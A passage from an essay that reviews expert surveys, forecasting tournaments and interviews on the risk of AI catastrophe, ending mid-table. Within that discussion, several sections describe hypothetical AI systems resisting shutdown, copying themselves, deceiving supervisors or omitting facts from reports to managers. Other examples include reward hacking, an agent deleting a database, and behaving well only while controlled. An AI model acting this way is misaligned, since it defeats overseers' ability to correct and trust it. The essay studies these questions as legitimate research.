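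| Group | Replies | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | Average chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 28% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 17% | 60% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 20% | 50% |
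| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 31% | 55% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". These labels are misleading, because Müller and Bostrom also say that the vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences, the most worried group in the survey, did technical work.

This group stood out for its belief in general AI: its members thought the field should return to pursuing general intelligence, and they expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level machines. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful will probably see more room for both extreme harm and extreme benefit, and this group did rate extremely good outcomes as more likely than the most cited authors did. A field that attracts people with these beliefs becomes more worried, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that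 this may happen in AI research generally. The group's concern also counts against a simple version of the incentive explanation, since its members had staked their careers on the technology that they rated as most dangerous.

The way Müller and Bostrom chose the groups may have exaggerated the contrast. They had organized or hosted the conferences, one of which was about the risks of general AI, and many respondents there therefore knew who was asking and why. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't responded and got three more replies. They compared these with the other replies only on predictions of when human-level machines would arrive, so the check doesn't show whether people who saw little danger had chosen not to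 respond.

The most cited authors gave an average of 8 percent, close to the 9 percent that Grace and colleagues found a decade later when they asked machine learning researchers a similar question. Both are averages, so it would be wrong to compare them with the medians from the surveys of specialists.

### A panel of risk experts in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from people who work on AI risks. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted between September and November 2025. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own.

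To qualify for the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or governance organization, or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Members therefore had experience with AI risks but didn't need to have trained a model. Of those who named their type of employer, 4 percent worked at a frontier AI company.

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from a database, colleagues nominated by participants, people approached through professional networks, and people who nominated themselves on a public form. They could track responses only for the first two groups, in which 163 of 826 people completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially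 worried about their own specialty.

The panel estimated a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. This was 8 points lower than if they carried on as before, which implies a chance of about 17 percent in that case. At most 125 people contributed to these estimates, because only 125 claimed expertise on the subject.

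A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An AI system that caused a few large banks to fail would count, even if nobody died. The 17 percent isn't directly comparable to machine learning researchers' 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, because the two groups answered different questions.

The response format may also have raised the estimates. Respondents spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which can tempt people to put a few points on every level. Even with precautions, the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If people give about 5 points to almost any risk, the 9 percent for misalignment reflects less concern than it appears to.

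The panel's five most severe risks included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as dangerous capabilities such as deception. The panel gave each about a 21 percent chance of catastrophe without extra precautions. Misalignment was not among the five, but the dangerous capabilities category includes harm by misaligned systems, so some worry about alignment was probably counted there.

The panel also disagreed about whether AI has goals. One member thought that harm would come from human values imprinted in a model, not from the model's own goals. Another objected that this takes the word "goal" too literally. If a coding agent deletes a company's database while finishing its task, that member would say it was pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one. Field found the same division between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. The panel members had worked on AI risks for years,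 so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to be the whole reason for their disagreement.

### Convinced by the arguments or convinced beforehand

AI safety specialists may be more concerned than machine learning researchers because they know the arguments better. Machine learning researchers know how to build models, but most have spent little time thinking about what a system more capable than people might do, which specialists think about for a living. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* supports this explanation from the specialists' side. It argues that most machine learning researchers have no confident set of beliefs under which advanced AI turns out well, but implicitly assume that things go well by default and see no need to change anything until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming.

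That may describe many researchers, but Field's respondents did give reasons. Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These beliefs may be mistaken, and the progress of the past two years has made them look weaker, but someone could hold them after considering the safety arguments carefully.

Alternatively, specialists may have entered the field because they were already convinced of the risk. Astral Codex Ten describes the people in the 2020 survey as already concerned about AI and as having dedicated their careers to the problem, so it is unsurprising that they were more worried than AI researchers in general. People interested in the subject can be very concerned even before they start a career in it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026)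 reports that the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 percent before the event.

A safety specialist may have been persuaded by the arguments about AI risk and have entered the field because of them. A survey of specialists would still exaggerate how persuasive those arguments are, because it would miss the people who weren't convinced. Suppose 100 students read a book about AI risk and 20 of them come away worried. Ten of those 20 become safety specialists, and the other 90 students do something else. A later survey of the specialists would find that all ten were worried, although the book had persuaded only one reader in five.

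Clarke and colleagues asked specialists how their views on one scenario had changed since their first year in AI safety or governance. In the scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now considered it less likely. If studying the arguments steadily made people more worried, most should have considered it more likely. They may only have decided that some other disaster would come first, and people don't always remember accurately what they used to think. Still, this scenario first drew many people's attention to AI risk, and most of the specialists seem to have been more worried about it when they entered the field than they were later.

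## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Unlike survey respondents, participants in a forecasting tournament have to give reasons for their answers and read other people's reasons, and they eventually find out whether they were right. If AI experts worry less because of what they know, they should give lower estimates of risk than capable outsiders, and their arguments should lower the outsiders' estimates. In the best-known tournament on the subject, the AI experts gave higher estimates than the outsiders, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

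### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years, so nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

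According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. A prize for a correct forecast about 2100 would come too late for most of them to use. So the Forecasting Research Institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, as described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

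The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates.

| Group | Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| College graduates | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' and slightly above the public's. AI experts gave a probability of 12 percent for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters gave about 2 percent. The AI experts here were therefore more concerned than either group.

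The expert sample was small and unusual, though. Only 29 AI experts gave a forecast for 2100, and only 15 people counted as general existential risk experts. About 42 percent of experts of all kinds had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51 percent, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters). A commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who took part were especially open to unorthodox beliefs, because spending months debating existential risk is a more unusual choice for a scientist than for a hobby forecaster.

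Nuclear specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters. Their median estimate for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55 percent, compared with 0.074 percent for superforecasters. The ratio was between seven and eight, as it was for AI. If understanding neural networks had raised the AI experts' estimates, nuclear specialists shouldn't differ from superforecasters by nearly the same factor. It seems likelier that people who take a danger seriously are more likely to sign up as experts on it.

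Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be a sign that the lower estimates are wiser, or it may reflect who took part. More than half the participants were superforecasters, and fewer of them dropped out, so people with low estimates may simply have found it easier to predict the forecasts of a group whose estimates were mostly low.

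Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Some participants gave mundane reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous and seemed to write their notes hastily. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, possibly including some "AI experts" who worked on things like robot arms.

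### Percentages and odds

The public's estimate of 2 percent, close to the AI experts' 3 percent, depended almost entirely on how the Institute asked the question. The college graduates first answered in percentages. They were then shown ten examples of events and their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). When they answered again in the form "1 in X", their median for extinction from AI by 2100 dropped from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

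The Institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Percentages probably draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write down 1 or 2. Someone who has just read about lightning and is answering in the form "1 in X" will look for a much smaller probability. Neither answer is strong evidence of what the person believes, and many people may have had no number in mind before they were asked.

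This makes small gaps between experts and the public nearly meaningless. The AI experts' 3 percent is one and a half times the public's estimate in percentages, but 900,000 times its estimate in odds. The Institute didn't give the odds version to the experts. If that version had lowered their median by a factor of a million, they would have appeared slightly less worried than the public did when answering in odds.

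An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would reduce 3 percent to about 1 in 20,000.

Machine learning researchers' answers to other questions do depend on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The even-chance date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although these are almost the same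 event. The predicted waits differ by a factor of two to four, far less than a million, but the questions were about dates and didn't involve very small probabilities.

Comparisons between experts and the public are most reliable when both groups answer in the same format and their answers differ widely. Even then, the format may affect one group more than the other.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

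In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a follow-up with fewer people and more time, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the Institute expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

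The Institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The project is useful for showing what happens when people who disagree argue properly.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. The two sides debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they summarized each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions where they could question risk experts, including one from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

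| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap shrank by about five points, mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which had increased after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

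"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than an extinction-level outcome, because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met the definition. But the strict definition doesn't account for the whole dispute, since the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

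### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. A good crux has an uncertain answer that would change the estimate substantially. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. (The weighted average of the two must equal her current estimate of 25 percent for her forecasts to be consistent.) By the Institute's measure, a question like this is roughly 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a question at least this informative.

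Finding questions that would bring the two sides together was harder. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent. People argue constantly about AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, but these didn't seem to be strong cruxes.

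The two groups mostly expected different evidence to change their forecasts. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. This may be because the sceptics thought a failure of alignment wouldn't kill everyone, rather than because they thought alignment was easy. If so, learning that alignment is very hard would change their estimates only a little.

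Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, but it could also be plain conformity. The project's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Slow change or a smarter species

The debate is the best available test of the reference class explanation, which predicts that people who agree on the facts will still disagree about the risk after seeing the same evidence. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. After both groups had spent eight weeks on the same arguments, the concerned group's median estimate of the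 risk was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Their starting comparisons also differed, as the explanation requires. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. One participant lowered an estimate after learning more about those extinctions, which is weak evidence that the comparison affected the estimates.

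However, the groups disagreed about some important facts. When asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant chose 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Someone who expects this to take four more centuries will see little risk from AI before 2100, whatever they compare AI with. The groups' estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would lead to extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being.

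So the disagreement may be largely about timing. The reference class explanation could still be right, because the year 2450 could come from assuming that the world changes slowly. But it could equally come from a view about robots, which some sceptics thought AI would need before it could do severe harm. To find out which, the Institute would have had to ask people at the start what they compared AI with, or randomly assign them a comparison to think about. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the comparisons from what people said while arguing, and people may pick whichever comparison suits their argument.

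The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* disagreed about what this meant. One thought the group needed such arguments to explain why it expected a break with the historical record, whereas sceptics could point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Another accepted this but thought it still counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people selected for their good judgment.

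That reply has some force, but it assumes the concerned group's view is the one that needs many steps. Another commenter noticed that the group's summary of its own position began with the point that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics had left this out when they summarized the same position. Five independent conditions with an even chance each will all hold only about 3 percent of the time. Disaster is therefore very unlikely if it requires all five, but nearly certain if survival requires them. Which calculation a person does depends on whether she expects survival or disaster by default.

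The project also weakens Field's suggestion that scepticism comes mostly from not knowing the safety literature. After about 80 hours of study, the sceptics could summarize the other side's arguments well (apart from that omission), but their median had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. The project is much weaker evidence on whether knowing machine learning makes people less worried, because the sceptics were mostly generalists. One of them said a question about computing prices was completely outside their expertise.

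Many of the sceptics considered their own risk estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had both treated AI as a priority for additional resources, although their estimates differed.

### A larger panel

In 2025 the Institute started a bigger project to follow opinions over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the American public. LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly, and its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

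The table combines two waves from the spring of 2026. The forecast of a harmful event comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the rest from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
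| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Experts and superforecasters were more hopeful about AI than the public, and also much more likely to expect serious harm. Both results could be explained by their expecting AI to do more. The public expected slower progress, which would leave AI less time to help or hurt people.

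This may not contradict Pew's finding that experts were less likely than the public to expect "major harm to humans". Pew let respondents decide what counted as major harm, while the Institute set the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a single bad train crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, so their high estimates don't show much about alignment.

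The panel's experts gave nearly the same answer as Pew's experts about AI's effect on the country. The panel's public was far more hopeful than Pew's, so the gap between experts and the public was about 16 points in the panel, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. The panel's public members are largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to resemble the country as a whole. They may know more about AI or like it more than the general public does, and the questions may also have differed in format. The size of the gap depends on which members of the public are asked, as well as which experts.

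The Institute also asked about a catastrophe nearer to extinction, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12 percent without assuming either pace. The newer panel appears less worried, even though AI had become far more capable since then. The most likely reason is that the newer panel contains different people, such as economists, and perhaps fewer who joined because they were already concerned.

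Combining the 2 and the 10 into one estimate would require knowing the probability of rapid progress. A widely repeated figure of 23 percent can't be used as that probability, because the panel was predicting what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. According to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its report after readers objected.

### Whether experts forecast AI accurately

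By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 10 percent and experts 25 percent.

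This is some evidence that knowing about AI helps people forecast it. It isn't very strong, because all four results reflect the same surprisingly fast improvement in language models. Over the full set of questions, which included the price of green hydrogen and the number of nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

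The machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 forecast coding progress reasonably well. They gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast was probably about two years too late. The error may be larger, because a task counted as feasible in the survey once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

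Their forecasts were much worse on mathematics. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer, including solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of several famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November 2026, three years after the survey, a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

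More recent forecasts were also too cautious. In August and September 2025, the Institute's expert panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so within 14 months, a period that would get only about 5 percent if the forecast were spread evenly over the years. One early result doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but the Olympiad medal and the results on the language tests also came early.

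For 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 2023 respondents predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents had. Forecasts also had not moved steadily earlier, then, as researchers learned more.

### From capability to risk

Whether people who underestimated AI also underestimated its dangers depends on why their risk estimates were low. The sceptics in the 2023 debate had already given powerful AI a 90 percent chance of existing by 2100, so becoming certain of it would raise their overall risk estimate from 0.12 to only about 0.13 percent. Nearly all of their optimism was about what happens once powerful AI exists, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them little evidence about that.

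Optimists and pessimists on the Institute's panel still agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level or transformative abilities by 2070. Quadrupling their original estimate of 0.38 percent gives about 1.5 percent, half of the AI experts' figure, so the superforecasters' expectation of slower progress may account for a good part of the difference between the two groups.

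Errors in forecasting AI capability most weaken the views of people who were unconcerned because advanced AI seemed remote, as it did to many of Field's respondents. These errors leave Narayanan and Kapoor's argument largely intact, as the two had predicted. The difficulty of alignment is a separate question, because a system that excels at mathematics may or may not do what its developers intend.

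Track records don't settle the question either. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus both did well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests and give higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the difference.

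Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did, which offers a better test. In 2022 they gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, while the handful of AI experts who answered gave 46 percent. By the spring of 2026, using a different definition, the panel's superforecasters expected AGI in 2047, three years earlier than its experts did. If superforecasters were unconcerned in 2022 mainly because they thought AGI was far away, their estimates of extinction risk should have risen a good deal. If the same people still put the risk at a fraction of a percent, they must have had some other reason for being unconcerned.

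## Interviews and experiments with risk arguments

In early 2022, Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, presented the argument for AI risk to machine learning researchers one step at a time. This method shows the step at which people stop agreeing with the argument, which a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe can't show.

Gates interviewed 97 researchers over Zoom, for 40 to 60 minutes each, before ChatGPT was released. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were selected at random from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the other five were recommended. The first e-mail didn't mention risks from advanced AI, so it shouldn't have especially attracted researchers who were already worried about them. About 90 percent of the researchers were men, their average age was about 31, and only three were full professors.

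Gates first asked whether and when AI would be capable enough to work as a company's chief executive, a level of capability they loosely called AGI. They then asked people to imagine telling this AI to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Goals like these are hard to express mathematically, so the AI might pursue something slightly different. Finally, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs approval for a plan and its managers want a one-page memo, it could leave out anything that might make them say no.

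| Claim | Gave an answer | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will exist one day | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the claim about designers' intentions in the same conversation, so at most 37 of 95 (39 percent) accepted it throughout. At most 40 of 91 (44 percent) accepted the claim about shutdown throughout.

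Even these figures may be too high. Gates wants more people to work on alignment and argued back when researchers objected. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates writes that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness to discussion, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Some of the agreement may therefore have been politeness. One person also did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked it.

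### Who accepted the arguments

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's later analysis of the interviews, found that more accomplished researchers tended to be more receptive to the arguments, the opposite of what the knowledge explanation would predict. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a person has written. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Gates looked at many such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some could be due to chance.

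The interviews also bear on Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the roughly 57 researchers who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (53 percent) accepted the claim about designers' intentions once Gates explained it, compared with about 64 percent of those who had heard of alignment. Unfamiliarity may account for some of the doubt, but many researchers who knew the term still had objections.

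The kind of machine learning people worked on may matter more. About 70 percent of researchers in reinforcement learning accepted the claim, compared with 43 percent in computer vision. Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding it, and people who do this often see a system earn the reward without doing the task. In one example from Gates's talk, designers rewarded a boat in a racing game for scoring points, and it went in circles collecting bonuses instead of racing. If experiences like this explain the difference, some technical knowledge makes people more worried. But the comparison included only 19 people from each field, and Gates advises against trusting it.

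### The main objections

Many researchers thought AGI was too far off to worry about. Of the 73 who expected AGI, 40 percent put it 50 to 200 years away and 18 percent put it more than 200 years away. This objection is old. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* found that researchers commonly answered such fears by saying the technology was far off. They included Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known people worried about AI.

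The strongest form of the objection is that people can't do much to make a machine safe before they know how it will work. Someone worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress without knowing about deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Gates accepted that waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away, but replied that it might be only 10, 20 or 40. That reply looks stronger now than it did in 2022. Estimating the date takes technical knowledge, although researchers have often predicted dates that were too late. A flood engineer might be better than they are at deciding how early to prepare for an uncertain danger, which doesn't take that knowledge.

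Other researchers doubted that present methods would ever lead to AGI. Some thought it would require a body or a full understanding of the brain, and some thought no machine could match human creativity. The most serious version of this doubt is that AGI will require a new approach, in which case today's systems would be a poor guide to its faults. Seven interviewees said they would need to know what type of AGI people were building before they could work on making it safe.

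Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. This is a good answer to people who think machine intelligence is impossible, but not to people who think deep learning is the wrong way to build it. To the second group, Gates pointed to new models from the spring of 2022, which suggested that adding computing power and data was still working. Knowing machine learning is a real advantage in judging whether deep learning is the right approach, but much less help in judging whether humans are special. Nine of the 30 people who said AGI would never happen also gave a date for it in the same interview.

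Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that led it to resist shutdown, or that humans or other AIs would supervise it. Some said people could simply switch it off. These objections are stronger together, because a system that runs only on its developer's computers, with a second AI checking what it does, would have to get past several barriers to keep itself running.

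Gates answered that an AI that reasons as well as people could foresee an attempt to stop it, and might copy itself over the internet or deceive its supervisors. Hiding the off switch wouldn't help for long, because the AI could work out that machines can be turned off. Gates conceded that no system in 2022 behaved like this. Gates also doubted that people would stop a project with so much money and power behind it. Experts in machine learning or computer security can judge the barriers to such behavior better than most people, but they have no special insight into whether a company would turn off its most profitable product.

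People can also reject the prediction of catastrophe and still think alignment needs deliberate work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, but that AI safety "will not be solved on its own".

Finally, some researchers expected ordinary testing to catch faults before they became dangerous. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes a careful version of this argument, which it calls "putting up bumpers", after the rails that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would build many largely independent ways to catch misalignment, such as examining a model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release. If five fully independent checks each missed a fifth of all faults, only about one fault in 3,000 would get past all five. But if one fault in 20 is of a kind that none of the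 checks can detect, at least one in 20 will get through, however many similar checks the developers add.

*AI safety seems hard to measure* describes one difficulty in testing AI as the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters, but he had only seen how they behaved while he was king. Similarly, an AI that behaves well under human control might act differently once it could take over, and nobody can test this cleanly.

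How serious the King Lear problem is depends partly on how suddenly AI gains power. The Alignment Newsletter summarizes conversations with four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default" and thought sudden jumps in progress were relatively unlikely. If they are right, each small increase in an AI's freedom partly tests whether the next one is safe. Technical knowledge helps a person judge how good the checks are, but people can understand the problem from ordinary experience, such as promoting a colleague and regretting it.

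Five or six months later, Gates e-mailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. About half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. A lasting effect was less common among those who had accepted the claim about designers' intentions (45 percent) than among the rest (about 60 percent). Some of the rest may have accepted the claim later, or may have left the interview with better reasons for rejecting it.

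### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how larger systems differ from smaller ones received the highest ratings. Gates's own talk about the interviews and Sam Bowman's article for researchers who work on language came next. Stuart Russell's 2014 comment and a piece by John Schulman were in the middle. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came second to last, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI that seeks power came last.

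Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Participants often complained that the readings were philosophical or speculative and asked for more empirical evidence.

However, the readings differed in content as well as in style and author. In the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers may have agreed with him because he said nothing they wanted to dispute. Another commenter thought people call an idea "speculative" when it comes from a stranger and insightful when it comes from someone they respect, and suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped.

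Gates's talk fits neither explanation well. It is all about alignment and existential risk, and Gates isn't an AI researcher, yet it did better than the comment by Russell, one of the world's best-known computer scientists. The talk may have benefited from answering objections from people much like the audience. It may also have benefited from participants knowing that Gates was running the survey, though Gates reports that they seemed happy to criticize. With 28 participants, none of this is certain. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether the readings changed anyone's mind, and the reading that researchers liked most may not have been the one that persuaded them most.

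### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured changes of mind. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

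About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from about 51 to 57 percent, and 54 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

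| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
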